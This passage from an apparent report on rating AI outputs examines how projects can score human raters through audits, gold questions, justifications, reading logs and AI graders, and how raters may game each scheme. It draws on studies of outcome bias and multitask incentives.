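Most of the examples so far assume that the expert knows the right answer. But a persuasive output can fool her too, and audits may then punish the raters it didn't fool.

Consider only the items that contain a flaw. A rater finds the flaw with probability q, the auditor finds it with probability a, and their mistakes are independent. They agree if both find the flaw or both miss it:

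agreement = qa + (1 − q)(1 − a)

A rater who approves everything agrees with the auditor whenever the auditor misses the flaw, which happens with probability 1 − a. Subtracting this from the first rater's agreement gives the benefit of looking for flaws:

gain = q(2a − 1)

If the rater finds 80% of flaws and the auditor finds 90%, the rater's agreement with the auditor is 64 percentage points higher than if she had approved everything. The gain falls to 16 points if the auditor finds 60% of flaws and to zero if the auditor finds 50%. If the auditor finds only 30%, checking for flaws lowers the rater's agreement by 32 points, and it would fall further if she found more of them.

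When a rater flags an item, her agreement with the auditor rises if the auditor upholds the flag and falls if the auditor rejects it. Looking for flaws therefore gives her higher agreement than approving everything only if the auditor upholds more than half of her flags. An auditor who finds slightly more than half of the flaws doesn't meet this threshold, because careful raters also raise false alarms.

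Suppose 10% of items contain flaws, the rater finds 80% of them, and the rater and auditor each wrongly flag 5% of sound items. The rater then flags 12.5 of every 100 items. The last column of the table gives the stake that would make care worth $0.60 an item at an audit rate of 20%.

| Flaws the auditor finds | Flags she upholds | Change in agreement from care | Stake needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66% | +4.0 points | $76 |
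| 90% | 59% | +2.4 points | $128 |
| 80% | 53% | +0.8 points | $400 |
| 70% | 47% | −0.9 points | No stake works |
| 50% | 34% | −4.1 points | No stake works |

Even with the best auditor in the table, the stake must be $76, compared with $10 in the first example. When flaws are rare, a rater who approves everything is usually right, and a random audit seldom catches her. Zarkoob and colleagues would audit flagged items more often, which gives careful raters more chances to earn the bonus, but only if the auditor can recognise a good flag.

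The calculation assumes that the auditor and the raters make mistakes independently. If the auditor and most raters miss the same subtle flaws, agreement will be high, and raters who find the flaws by checking for longer than the auditor will lose money.

A project can estimate its auditors' detection rate by planting flaws in the items it sends them. If an auditor finds 20 of 40 planted flaws, her true rate is probably between 35% and 65%, which is too low for the items in the table. The project can also give a sample of rejected flags to another expert with more time. If that expert upholds many of them, the project has been penalizing raters for good work.

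### Waiting until the answer is known

The condition for spot checks also applies to later verification, except that the chance that events will settle the rating replaces the audit rate. If events settle 10% of ratings, the stake in the first example would have to be $20. If a rater also thinks there is a 30% chance that she will leave before then and lose the bonus, the required stake rises to about $29.

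Delay also makes it harder for raters to learn. A rater who hears in October that she has been misreading a type of source since March may have made the same mistake thousands of times.

Some rating errors are also more likely than others to be discovered later. If a company publishes the answers that raters approve and discards those they reject, only the wrong approvals are likely to be discovered, so a rater could avoid being proved wrong by rejecting everything. To prevent this, the project has to investigate a random sample of the rejected answers too.

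Even when later events show whether a rating was right, luck can hide differences in accuracy between raters. Suppose one rater's verdicts on forecasts are right 70% of the time and another's 60% of the time. After 20 verified ratings each, the weaker rater has about a 31% chance of doing at least as well as the stronger one. After 200 each, the chance is about 2%.

### Why evaluators give luck too much weight

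A manager who knows how unreliable a single result is may still be swayed by it. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students a series of medical decisions to rate from −3 ("incorrect and inexcusable") to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead.

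The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician faced the same odds in both versions. Across all the matched cases, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70 points. The students rated both versions of each decision, and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, so the experiment may have understated the effect.

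In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and replaced the original design, in which everyone had rated both versions. People again rated decisions more favourably when they turned out well.

Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result can be fair evidence about a decision when the evaluator doesn't know what information the decision maker had. A project that sees only a rater's label is in this position, so a wrong label is a reason to suspect careless work. But if an auditor has a full record of what the rater searched for and found, the result of that one item mostly reflects luck and adds little evidence about the rater's work.

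Hindsight bias, a related problem, makes people who know a result overestimate how predictable it was. *Looking back on the London Olympics* (Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch) treats hindsight and outcome effects on evaluations as independent. If they are, reminding an auditor of the original odds won't be enough to prevent outcome bias. Baron and Hershey's students knew the odds, and the outcome still swayed them. It is safer for the auditor to grade the rater's reasoning before learning how the item turned out.

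### Marking people down for finding nothing

Financial auditors face a similar problem when they investigate something suspicious that turns out to be innocent. In an experiment reported in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (Brazel, Jackson and colleagues, 2016), 96 supervisors read about a junior auditor who had noticed an inconsistency in a client's accounts and run extra tests. They rated the auditor higher when the tests uncovered a misstatement than when they didn't, even though the auditor had the same evidence and acted the same way in both cases.

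Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) found almost the same result in a replication with 89 supervisors from two large firms. On a scale from −5 to 5, where 0 meant "met expectations", supervisors gave the junior auditor an average of 3.26 when the extra work revealed a misstatement and 1.65 when it revealed none. Both ratings were above expectations, but the second was about half the first.

The replication also tested whether a note in the budget file would reduce the gap in marks. The note, which only some supervisors saw, explained why the junior auditor had exceeded the time allowed. It did not reduce the gap, but when the tests had found nothing, it made supervisors more likely to regard the extra hours as a normal cost of auditing. In the 2016 experiment, consulting the supervisor during the work had also made little difference.

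A rater does the same kind of work when she spends ten minutes on a suspicious sentence and finds it accurate. If one suspicious sentence in five is wrong, four in five searches will look like wasted time to a manager who counts only the errors she finds. A strict time limit per item has the same effect.

Rewarding fruitless searches can also backfire. In *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer studied rewards for auditors whose scepticism was appropriate but uncovered no misstatement. *Encouraging Skepticism in Auditors* (Shipman, 2021) reproduces the researchers' summary of three experiments, in which such a reward could make auditors less sceptical on later tasks. The auditors saw the reward as better than expected and then became reluctant to take further risks. Scepticism increased when a supervisor rewarded it consistently. A rating project therefore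 has reason to pay routinely for the time that sensible checks take, instead of giving occasional prizes for thoroughness.

### Questions that never resolve

Some ratings cannot be checked against a later event. For example, a rater might have to estimate the probability that an AI's summary of a historical dispute would mislead a typical reader. For questions like this, a project can use reciprocal scoring, in which it asks each rater to predict the median answer of a separate group of skilled judges and scores her on how close she comes. If she expects those judges to be careful and well informed, her best prediction of their answer should be close to her best estimate of the truth.

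This is a form of peer comparison and can fail in the same way. Suppose a rater thinks there is a 30% chance that the summary is misleading but expects the other group to say 15%, because its confident style will persuade them. If her score depends only on the squared distance from the group's answer, she can expect the best score by saying 15%.

A project can reduce this incentive by investigating some items thoroughly. If it investigates a random third of them after the ratings are in and scores those ratings against the findings with the same squared-error rule, the rater's best answer moves to 20% (⅓ × 30% + ⅔ × 15%). If the project can't investigate any items, it has to rely on the quality of the second group. It can choose people with good records on questions that did resolve and keep the two groups from communicating, but neither precaution will reveal a mistake that both groups make.

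## Scoring how raters reach their judgments

A project can score the work behind a rater's labels as well as check the labels themselves. Scoring the work doesn't require a stored answer, but it does require a record of how the rater worked, and raters can fake most records.

### From checklists to free justifications

The forms in this table run from the tightest, where the project dictates every step, to the loosest, where raters choose and explain their own method.

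| Form | What the project records | Who grades it | Main cost | What a rater can fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required checklist | A tick for each step | Software | A few seconds per item | Ticking steps she skipped |
| Log of searches and reading | Searches, pages opened, time on each passage | Software, with a reviewer for odd cases | Special software, slower reading, less privacy | Opening pages without reading them |
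| Quoted evidence | A passage that supports the rating | Software checks that the passage exists, and a person checks that it supports the rating | Some extra time, especially for new raters | Pasting the first passage that looks relevant |
| Free justification | Reasons in the rater's own words | A reviewer or an AI model, using a rubric | Time to write and time to read | Inventing reasons, or having a chatbot write them |

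Software can easily grade the tighter forms, but it can confirm only that an action took place. For example, a log may show that a rater kept a source open for 40 seconds, but not whether she read it. A free justification reveals more about her thinking, but someone has to read it.

Suppose a rater earning $15 an hour takes a minute to write a justification, and a reviewer earning $40 an hour takes a minute to grade it. The justification and its review together cost 92 cents, more than the 60 cents for the rating itself at 25 ratings an hour. If raters write justifications for only a random fifth of items, the average extra cost falls to 18 cents per item.

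### Grading two justifications

Suppose an AI's answer includes the sentence "The Eiffel Tower, which opened in 1889, was the world's tallest structure until the Empire State Building overtook it in 1931." The right rating is "Inaccurate", because the Chrysler Building overtook the tower in 1930.

Rater A chooses "Accurate" and writes: "The tower's website confirms that it opened in 1889 and was the tallest structure in the world. An encyclopedia confirms that the Empire State Building opened in 1931 and was then the tallest building in the world. The dates are correct."

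Rater B chooses "Inaccurate" and writes: "Wrong building. The Chrysler Building passed it in 1930."

A short rubric might produce these grades.

| Criterion | Maximum | A, from a hurried reviewer | A, from a careful reviewer | B, from either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a source for each claim | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| The rating follows from the evidence | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Looked for evidence against the rating | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
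| Total | 10 | 7 | 4 | 4 |

The hurried reviewer clearly prefers the wrong answer. The careful reviewer notices that A's sources don't rule out another building between 1889 and 1931, but still scores the two raters equally.

B's low grade is partly fair because the reviewer can't see where the fact came from, but B could fix this by adding one link. A's mistake is harder to fix with better writing, and only the last criterion addresses it. If A had searched for the tallest structure in 1930, she would have found the Chrysler Building. A rubric that gives points for such searches is more useful than one that counts sources.

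### What reading behaviour reveals

In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded how people read before choosing between two answers. They blurred the text on the screen and let raters reveal it by moving the mouse. The 300 raters, recruited on Prolific, each judged ten pairs, and three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs.

In 54% of cases, raters went back to a passage they had already left, most often in the answer they ended up choosing. They also tended to skip the ends of answers, especially those they rejected. Raters who agreed with one another reread significantly more often, while those who disagreed switched more between the two answers and read more slowly (338 milliseconds per word, compared with 315). The share of words read did not differ significantly between the two groups.

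These patterns are weak evidence of quality. The published test statistic for re-reading corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06 if it covers all 3,000 or so judgments. The study also measured agreement, not accuracy. When two answers are close in quality, careful raters could switch between them more and also disagree more, so switching may be a sign of a difficult item rather than a poor rater.

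The two measures also overlap. Someone who reads answer A, then B, then A again has both re-read an answer and switched between answers. A project that rewarded re-reading and penalised switching would reward and penalise the same movement.

### What happens when a project pays for a trace

A trace such as re-reading can help show how careful a rater is, because raters have no reason to fake it. Suppose careful raters re-read 60% of items and careless ones 40%. Over 50 items, a careful rater will re-read about 30 and a careless one about 20, a difference that helps tell them apart.

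Suppose the project pays two cents for each re-read item. De Langis and colleagues counted a second of mouse movement over a passage as reading. At $15 an hour, a second costs a rater less than half a cent, so everyone can profit by briefly moving the cursor over an answer. If both groups then "re-read" 95% of items, the project can no longer use the log to tell them apart.

This can happen even without a bonus. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) cites a field experiment by Nagin and colleagues in which call-centre workers strategically adjusted their behaviour to how closely managers monitored them. Keeping the scored activities secret, as in the forecasting tournament, makes this harder.

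Reading logs are safer for deciding whose work to audit than for setting pay. If a rater spends four seconds on pairs of 300-word answers, an expert should look at her ratings, but the log alone is weak grounds for docking her pay. To check whether a trace is still useful, the project can compare it with accuracy on planted flaws before and after raters learn that it counts. If re-reading rises but accuracy doesn't, the project is paying for activity that doesn't improve the ratings.

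### Asking raters to quote their evidence

Quotations are harder to fake than mouse movements, because the rater has to find a suitable passage. In *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), McDonnell, Lease and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to judge how relevant 700 web pages were to particular searches. One version required only a rating, while another, for the same five cents, also required workers to copy two or three sentences from the page.

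When the researchers counted only relevant and irrelevant pages, individual workers matched the expert verdict 65% of the time without quotations and 80% of the time with them. The researchers ignored the content of the quotations in this comparison, so requiring quotations seems to have helped even though nobody graded them. When five workers judged each page, their combined accuracy was 86% without quotations and 92% with them.

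The extra work took little time. Workers who had completed at least 20 tasks averaged 29 seconds per task with quotations and 27 without, although the difference was larger while they were learning. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020) notes that an earlier study by Zaidan and colleagues found that marking evidence doubled the time.

Requiring a quotation probably helps most when raters would otherwise hardly read the item. This may explain why it helped on Mechanical Turk, where workers earned five cents whatever they clicked, while justifications made no difference in the experiment on imaginary bugs, where participants earned money for accuracy. Mechanical Turk workers also choose their own tasks, so some careless people may have avoided the version with more work.

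McDonnell and colleagues also tried showing each rating and its quotation to a second worker, who could confirm or change the rating. One reviewer brought accuracy to 85%, nearly as high as five workers achieved without quotations, at ten cents a page instead of 25. The paper reports that reviewers corrected 82% of the first workers' errors and introduced none. Those figures imply an accuracy of 96%, which matches the result for four reviewers combined, so a project shouldn't expect one reviewer to do as well.

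In another analysis, the researchers discarded ratings whose quotations had little in common with other workers' quotations for the same page, and combined accuracy rose from 92% to 96%. As with other forms of peer comparison, raters who know that matching counts could all take the same shortcut, such as quoting the opening paragraph.

Recent projects more often ask raters to explain their judgments in their own words. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), raters had to justify 28% of their preferences. Trained auditors graded the justifications high, medium or low, and the project removed raters who repeatedly wrote poor ones, pasted text or seemed to be using AI. It removed more than 350 people for failing several quality or performance checks.

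In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) asked raters to compare two actions by an AI assistant and mark whether either revealed private information, and required a justification for every item. The website enforced a minimum length and warned raters whose answers contradicted one another. An AI model flagged vague justifications, and the researchers reviewed people with many flags before removing anyone. AI judges became more reliable when the researchers showed them the human labels and justifications for other answers to the same prompt.

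### What a project can learn from reasons

Process scoring is most valuable when outcome scoring isn't possible because there is nothing to compare the label with. For example, if a rater prefers the shorter of two answers about green lakes because the longer one adds irrelevant advice on garden ponds, a reviewer can check whether the longer answer contains that advice and whether the user asked for it.

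Scoring the process also protects raters from bad luck. A rater who relies on a reputable encyclopedia that happens to be wrong will fail an outcome check, but she can still earn full marks for her process.

Perhaps the greatest benefit of reasons is that they show why a rating is wrong. In one of McDonnell and colleagues' examples, a worker judged a page "Definitely Not Relevant" to a search for dogs to adopt, but quoted a passage about dogs that needed new homes. The reviewer concluded that the worker had clicked the wrong button, an error that more training wouldn't have prevented. In another example, a reviewer lowered a page's rating because it listed Australian organisations and she suspected that the searcher lived in the US. The instructions did not mention a country, so adding a sentence to the guidelines could settle the disagreement.

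Reasons can also expose mistakes in a project's own gold answers. In an early trial by McDonnell and colleagues, the workers agreed with one of the researchers, but neither agreed with the experts. Nobody could work out why, because the experts had left only labels. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2018) later used reasons to study this kind of disagreement on a larger scale in *Crowd vs. Expert*, collecting about 25,000 crowd judgments for 5,000 pairs of pages and search topics.

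### Justifications written after the verdict

These benefits depend on whether the justification describes how the rater actually decided. Most rating websites ask for the label first and the reasons afterwards, which lets people decide on a hunch and then find arguments for it.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, showed how easily people do this. Fifty raters on Prolific each chose the better answer in 20 pairs and had to justify ten of their choices. For four of those ten, the website secretly displayed the answer they had rejected and told them they had chosen it. The raters did not report 91% of these swaps.

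One rater had chosen an answer that linked the name Lucifer to Venus as the morning star. The website then displayed the other answer, which called Lucifer itself a planet. The rater praised it for giving "specific and accurate information". Justifications like this one were as long as genuine ones and took as long to write, so a reviewer would not have spotted them by length or timing.

The 91% figure probably overstates how many people were fooled. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the justification explicitly mentioned it, and some raters may have noticed without saying so. The page also hid the answer they had chosen. Even so, the experiment shows that people can write acceptable reasons for a choice they didn't make.

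A project can reduce the problem by asking raters for evidence before the label and keeping both answers on the screen. It should also tell raters in advance that they may have to justify themselves, since telling people afterwards showed no benefit in the experiment on personality predictions.

Vague praise that would fit either answer is a common sign that the rater wrote the reasons after deciding. A reviewer can test for this by reading a justification with the label hidden and guessing which answer it supports. If she can't tell, the justification contains little evidence about how the rater decided. The test catches empty reasons but not inventive ones like those in Wu's experiment.

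### Reviewers who reward good writing

A reviewer who sees only a justification may end up grading how well it is written. In *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026), people and an LLM sorted interview passages into themes and explained their choices. Experts scored the LLM's explanations 3.80 on average and the human ones 2.73. The LLM outscored people more consistently on explanations than on how well the themes covered the interviews.

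*Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) reports a similar gap. Participants rated a human's and an AI's annotations about equally when judging them sentence by sentence. When they had to choose one annotator overall, 44% preferred the AI and 23% the human, apparently because of the AI's style and structure. The LLM's explanations in the interview study may really have been better, but the two results suggest that a rater who submits a chatbot's explanation could outscore a colleague who writes her own.

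Good arguments can also change what a reviewer believes about the item. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how plausible the right answer and a wrong answer were for 100 common-sense questions from two collections. Some people also read an argument by GPT-4o for or against the answer. The table shows how average ratings differed from those in an earlier study without arguments.

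| What people read | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Argument for the answer | −0.26 and −0.44 | +0.47 and +0.45 |
| Argument against the answer | −1.39 and −1.08 | −0.49 and −0.45 |
| Both arguments | −0.75 and −0.65 | +0.05 and −0.17 |

The first number in each cell is for questions about social situations and the second is for general knowledge. Arguments against right answers had the largest effect, lowering those answers' ratings by more than a point. Even arguments for right answers lowered their ratings, perhaps because defending something obvious makes it seem doubtful.

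People who read both sides still rated right and wrong answers more similarly than people who read no arguments. The gap between the ratings was about 1.0 point instead of 1.8 on the social questions, and 1.5 instead of 1.9 on the others. Because these were different groups of people, some of the change could come from differences between the groups, but that probably doesn't explain why the two kinds of argument had opposite effects on ratings of wrong answers.

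A reviewer should rate the item herself before reading the rater's justification. Tamber and colleagues similarly required their raters to submit a judgment before seeing an AI's comparison of the two actions.

A project can measure how much its reviewers reward style by giving them the same reasons in plain and in polished prose and comparing the grades. It can also check whether raters with high grades are good at finding planted flaws, since readers' grades were a weak guide to accuracy in the forecasting tournament. If grades rise from month to month but raters don't find more flaws, the raters are probably learning to write for the reviewers.

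### Reviewers who disagree about good reasoning

Two reviewers can also read the same justification and disagree about its quality. They seem to agree most when the rubric is narrow. For *PALMs* (2026), two people with relevant knowledge graded AI-written explanations of people's preferences on a five-point scale. Their Cohen's kappa was between 0.61 and 0.71, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But they mostly graded how well each explanation used an assigned theory, such as a list of moral values, which depends much less on a reviewer's own standards than grading whether the reasoning is "sound".

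Disagreement between reviewers matters most when pay depends on their grades. Suppose one reviewer gives an average of 3.5 points and another gives 3.0 for work of the same quality, and the bonus starts at 3.25. Typical raters will earn the bonus if they get the first reviewer and miss it if they get the second. Under process scoring, their pay then depends on luck in who reviews their work instead of luck in how events turn out. The sign of this problem is that a rater's grades change when her reviewer does. The project can assign reviewers at random and correct for harsh ones, as the tournament did, but it should also have two people grade some of the same justifications to measure how often they disagree.

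A project could ask reviewers to pick the better of two justifications instead of using a rubric. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compared these methods on texts designed to differ in quality. Comparisons identified the better text more reliably than rubric judgments and were faster, with a median of 1.92 minutes versus 4.73. However, under one assumption, about two-thirds of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length. Better texts may be longer, but raters would have a reason to pad their justifications if they knew reviewers were comparing them.

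### Letting an AI grade the work

An AI grader costs far less than a human reviewer, but raters may work differently if they know no person will read what they write. Almog and colleagues tested this in November 2024 with 208 people on Prolific, who wrote captions for 20 photographs of everyday scenes. The researchers told each person, at random, that either ChatGPT or a human would grade the captions for interest, effort and accuracy. Everyone earned $8, plus $1 for each caption that ranked in the top 30% for its photograph.

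ChatGPT, using the model GPT-4o, and three graduate students then graded all the captions out of 9, whichever grader the writer had expected.

| Average per caption | Writer expected ChatGPT | Writer expected a person |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 251 characters | 229 characters |
| Time | 85 seconds | 94 seconds |
| Share with pasted text | 20.1% | 10.4% |
| Grade from ChatGPT | 6.05 | 6.32 |
| Grade from the students | 5.07 | 4.97 |

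People who expected ChatGPT wrote more in less time and pasted text about twice as often. ChatGPT graded their captions lower, while the students graded them slightly higher. The students' preference came from the pasted captions, which scored well. When the researchers looked at pasted and unpasted captions separately, the students' grades did not differ significantly between the groups.

The researchers conclude that expecting an AI grader lowers quality, because both kinds of grader gave lower marks to captions by people who expected an AI when they compared captions of equal length. That comparison is open to doubt because which grader people expected affected how much they wrote, and longer captions earned higher grades. Adjusting for length therefore removes part of the effect the experiment was meant to measure. The results are better evidence that people wrote differently for an AI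 than that they wrote worse.

The difference in pasting also depends on few people. Just 26 participants, who each pasted text into at least 18 of their 20 captions, did most of the pasting in the experiment. The gap between the groups equals about ten such people. Captions also differ from justifications, although both are short texts that are easy to delegate to a chatbot.

Grading all 4,160 captions with ChatGPT cost $11.67, or about 0.3 cents per caption, plus a day of programming. Having students grade them cost $6,480, or $1.56 per caption for three grades.

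The researchers also found that when ChatGPT had to apply all three criteria at once, it sometimes gave the same grade and explanation for each. Asking about one criterion at a time solved this. A project should also have people regrade a random sample of the justifications, because raters can run theirs through a similar model and revise them until the grade is high. If the AI's grades rise over time and the human grades don't, raters have probably learned what the AI grades highly.

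### Borrowed text

A chatbot can now write a plausible reason for a random answer in seconds. In 2020, Kutlu and colleagues could reasonably argue that inventing one would take at least as much effort as doing the task honestly. Almog and colleagues cite an estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues that about 30% of Prolific workers used an LLM for a summarising task. Restrictions on copying and pasting halved that use.

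Asking people directly reveals only some of their use of AI tools. In the caption experiment, 13 of the 208 participants admitted to using a tool such as ChatGPT. When the researchers offered $1 for correctly predicting whether detection software would flag any of their captions, 29 people predicted that it would. Only half of the 26 participants who pasted the most predicted a flag.

Some researchers use AI-detection software to exclude people. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers had to explain their preference between two literary passages, and the researchers removed anyone whose explanations the detector Pangram identified as AI-written. A rating project should be careful with this approach because false alarms accumulate over months of work. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of honest justifications, a rater who writes 50 of them has a 64% chance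 of at least one false flag. The project should look for repeated flags and other evidence, such as 80 words appearing in the text box within three seconds or several raters using the same unusual phrases.

AI answers often include reasons to believe them, and a rater can rephrase these as her own justification without checking anything. Software can measure how much of a justification repeats the output, but some repetition is legitimate because the rater has to identify the claim she is discussing. Copying is easier to see when the claim, the outside evidence and the reasoning go in separate boxes, because an evidence box that contains only the AI's words doesn't show that the rater checked them.

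## Choosing and combining schemes for a particular rating task

Each scheme depends on something a project may not have, such as an answer known to be correct, a skilled auditor or a procedure worth following. A manager can therefore rule out most schemes by checking which of these are available for the task.

### Measuring behaviour or results

Ouchi described a general version of this choice in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (1979). He argued that an organisation can measure only its employees' behaviour and the results of that behaviour. Measuring behaviour works if the organisation knows which steps produce a good result.

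| | Can measure the result | Can't measure the result |
|---|---|---|
| Knows which steps work | Measure either (Apollo moon programme) | Measure behaviour (tin-can factory) |
| Doesn't know which steps work | Measure results (fashion boutique) | Measure neither (research laboratory) |

If everyone in a can factory follows the right steps, the manager knows the cans are good without inspecting them. Nobody can write such rules for choosing dresses that will sell, but a boutique can track each buyer's sales and markdowns. Managers of the Apollo moon program could have judged either the steps or the result. Ouchi would normally choose the cheaper option, but a single failure would have cost so much that hundreds of ground controllers monitored every step.

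A research laboratory can't control its work by supervising the steps or measuring the results, because nobody knows the steps to a discovery and its value may take decades to become clear. Ouchi thought such organisations have to choose people carefully and rely on shared professional values, which he called clan control. He warned that unreliable measurements tend to reward a narrow range of harmful behaviour. He illustrated his theory with examples but didn't test it on raters or anyone else.

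### Four questions to ask in order

1. **Can anyone find out the right answer?** If careful experts would still disagree after as much time as they wanted, there is no accuracy to score, and the manager should go to question 3.
2. **How soon will the project know, and how reliably?** If it can know within days and the check is rarely wrong, outcome accountability is the natural choice. If the answer takes months, or persuasive outputs fool the auditor so often that careful raters lose money, the results are safer as feedback than as a basis for pay.
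3. **Does the project know a good procedure?** "Search for evidence against the claim" is a procedure. "Think carefully" isn't, because a reviewer can't tell whether a rater did it.
4. **Does following the procedure lead to right answers?** If so, process accountability can work even where the project can't check most ratings. If not, it pays raters to go through the motions.

A project can test the last point by teaching the procedure to a random half of its raters and comparing how many planted flaws each half catches. Comparing raters who already follow the procedure with those who don't is less reliable, because those who follow it may also be more careful in other ways.

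A project that can't check results and has no proven procedure is in the same position as Ouchi's laboratory. The list leaves out how complex the task seems because there is only weak evidence that complexity determines which of the two kinds of accountability suits a task.

### What raters will neglect

Even a reliable measure can do harm if it covers only part of the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss teachers paid by test scores, who may neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking to drill the skills tested.

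Holmstrom and Milgrom prove an extreme version of this for a builder who can spend time on something the client measures, such as finishing on schedule, or something the client can't measure, such as attention to detail. They assume the builder cares only about his total working time, will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage, and produces nothing of value if he ignores the unmeasured part. Any bonus for finishing on schedule then leads him to spend all his time on that, so the best contract is a fixed wage, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

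Suppose a rater will willingly spend six minutes on a long answer, and the value of her rating is the minutes she spends on facts multiplied by the minutes she spends on reasoning. At a fixed wage, she can spend three minutes on each, which gives a value of 9. If a bonus for facts leads her to spend eight minutes on facts and none on reasoning, she works two minutes longer, but the rating's value falls to zero.

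Real raters are unlikely to switch so completely. For less extreme cases, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula gives the best bonus. Without risk or measurement error, it comes to this:

bonus = value of measured work − (value of unmeasured work × displacement)

Displacement is the amount of unmeasured work that a rater gives up for each extra minute of measured work. Suppose an extra minute of measured work on facts is worth 50 cents to the project, and an extra minute of unmeasured work on reasoning is worth 80 cents. If each added minute on facts displaces half a minute on reasoning, the best bonus is 10 cents a minute. If it displaces three-quarters of a minute, the result is negative and the project shouldn't pay a bonus. But if checking the facts makes the reasoning easier to follow, so that the rater spends a quarter of a minute more on reasoning, the best bonus is 70 cents a minute. Risk-averse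 raters and noisy measurements both reduce the best bonus.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest splitting the job. One worker does the tasks that are easy to measure and gets a strong bonus, while another does the rest for steadier pay. A rating project could have one group check the facts in an answer and another judge whether it is useful.

### Control, new methods and trust

A project also has to decide how much it wants raters to depart from its guidelines. Patil and colleagues describe process accountability as better for control and outcome accountability as better for innovation. Suppose a model starts citing real books with invented page numbers. Raters who are accountable for following a guideline to "confirm that the source exists" can stop once they have found the book, without catching the error. Making them accountable for accuracy gives them a reason to look further.

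People who are accountable for outcomes can abandon good rules. Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, found that group norms could weaken this tendency. Raters who find a better method under outcome accountability may also never write it down, so a project should ask its most accurate raters how they work.

Managers often choose between the schemes based on how much they trust the people they manage. Patil and colleagues describe a field study by Tetlock and colleagues in which people who suspected workers of opportunism tended to favour outcome accountability, which seems harder to fake. Participants still disagreed when they were given evidence of cheating. When they learned that teachers had manipulated test scores, liberals mostly blamed the scoring system and conservatives mostly blamed the teachers. The reactions reversed when corporate managers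 had manipulated figures on minority hiring.

A manager who discovers that raters are sharing gold answers could conclude either that they need closer monitoring or that they have too little time per item. Before adding monitoring, she could give a randomly chosen group more time and see whether they still share answers.

Surveillance also has drawbacks besides its cost. Ouchi argued that obvious monitoring offends people's sense of autonomy and leaves them merely compliant, so they need even closer supervision. Patil and colleagues cite experiments in which controls that conveyed distrust made people less creative and less trustworthy. They recommend giving people a real chance to explain themselves, which for raters could mean a right to challenge a grade.

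### How rating differs from forecasting

Outcome accountability did best in the tournament, but few rating projects offer the same conditions.

| Condition | Forecasting tournament | Rating AI outputs |
|---|---|---|
| What settles the answer | An event, under rules fixed in advance | Usually another person's verdict, and sometimes nothing |
| Feedback | Accuracy scores about three times a month | None on most ordinary items |
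| Form of the answer | A probability that people can revise | Usually one label |
| Choice of method | Free | Often limited by guidelines and time limits |
| Number of items | Up to 137 in ten months | Around 25 an hour for single sentences |

Rating work has far more items, which makes it easier to separate skill from luck. But it usually lacks independent answers and regular feedback, and without these a rater can't learn which of her methods work.

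Gold questions supply both, but if the project tells a rater which ones she missed, she will recognise them next time. The project can avoid this by explaining the answers only when it retires the questions. A project that retires 50 questions a month could give each rater a monthly report on them, much as the tournament gave its forecasters regular scores.

### Checking one factual sentence

An expert can usually check a sentence such as "These elements act as fertilizers for algae" in minutes, and the project has a good procedure for doing so. Apollo was in the same position, but one wrong label seldom causes a disaster, so the project can choose whichever kind of accountability costs less. Jain and colleagues had raters check sentences instead of whole answers because reliable reference verdicts were easier to collect for sentences.

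The best choice here is outcome accountability, with a required quotation as a light check on process. The project pays by the hour, plus a small bonus that rises linearly with accuracy. One item in ten is a test, as hard as the ordinary work, and the tests are split equally between planted flaws and sound sentences. A rater who works 20 hours a week will complete about 200 test items in four weeks. If she is right 80% of the time, her score will have a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

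Raters should quote a source for every verdict, including "Accurate", because otherwise approving a sentence takes less work than rejecting it. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied people who corrected labels suggested by an AI and found that they had a weak tendency to report too few errors, which reduced their workload.

The strongest objection to the bonus is that it may have no effect. Google DeepMind's bonus brought no clear overall improvement, and in *Bias in the Loop*, offering extra pay to the top performers made no meaningful difference.

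AI fact-checkers strengthen this objection. Jain and colleagues built one that was right on 87.7% of all sentences, well above individual raters, so they used people only for the 280 sentences it was unsure about. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the raters' majority verdict 71.3%. If projects send people only the hard sentences, the stored answers will probably be least reliable for the work that people still do.

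The bonus should therefore stay small, and the project should drop it if a pilot shows no benefit. The project should keep the test items either way, because it still needs to know how accurate its raters are and what to teach them.

### Choosing between two open-ended answers

The two answers about green lakes fail the first question because careful people will disagree about the advice on garden ponds. Such disagreement is common in preference work. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which built a large preference dataset, repeatedly found pairs that even trained annotators couldn't confidently decide. Some parts of a good procedure are known, such as reading both answers to the end, but nobody can show that the procedure leads to the right choice for a pair that has no right choice.

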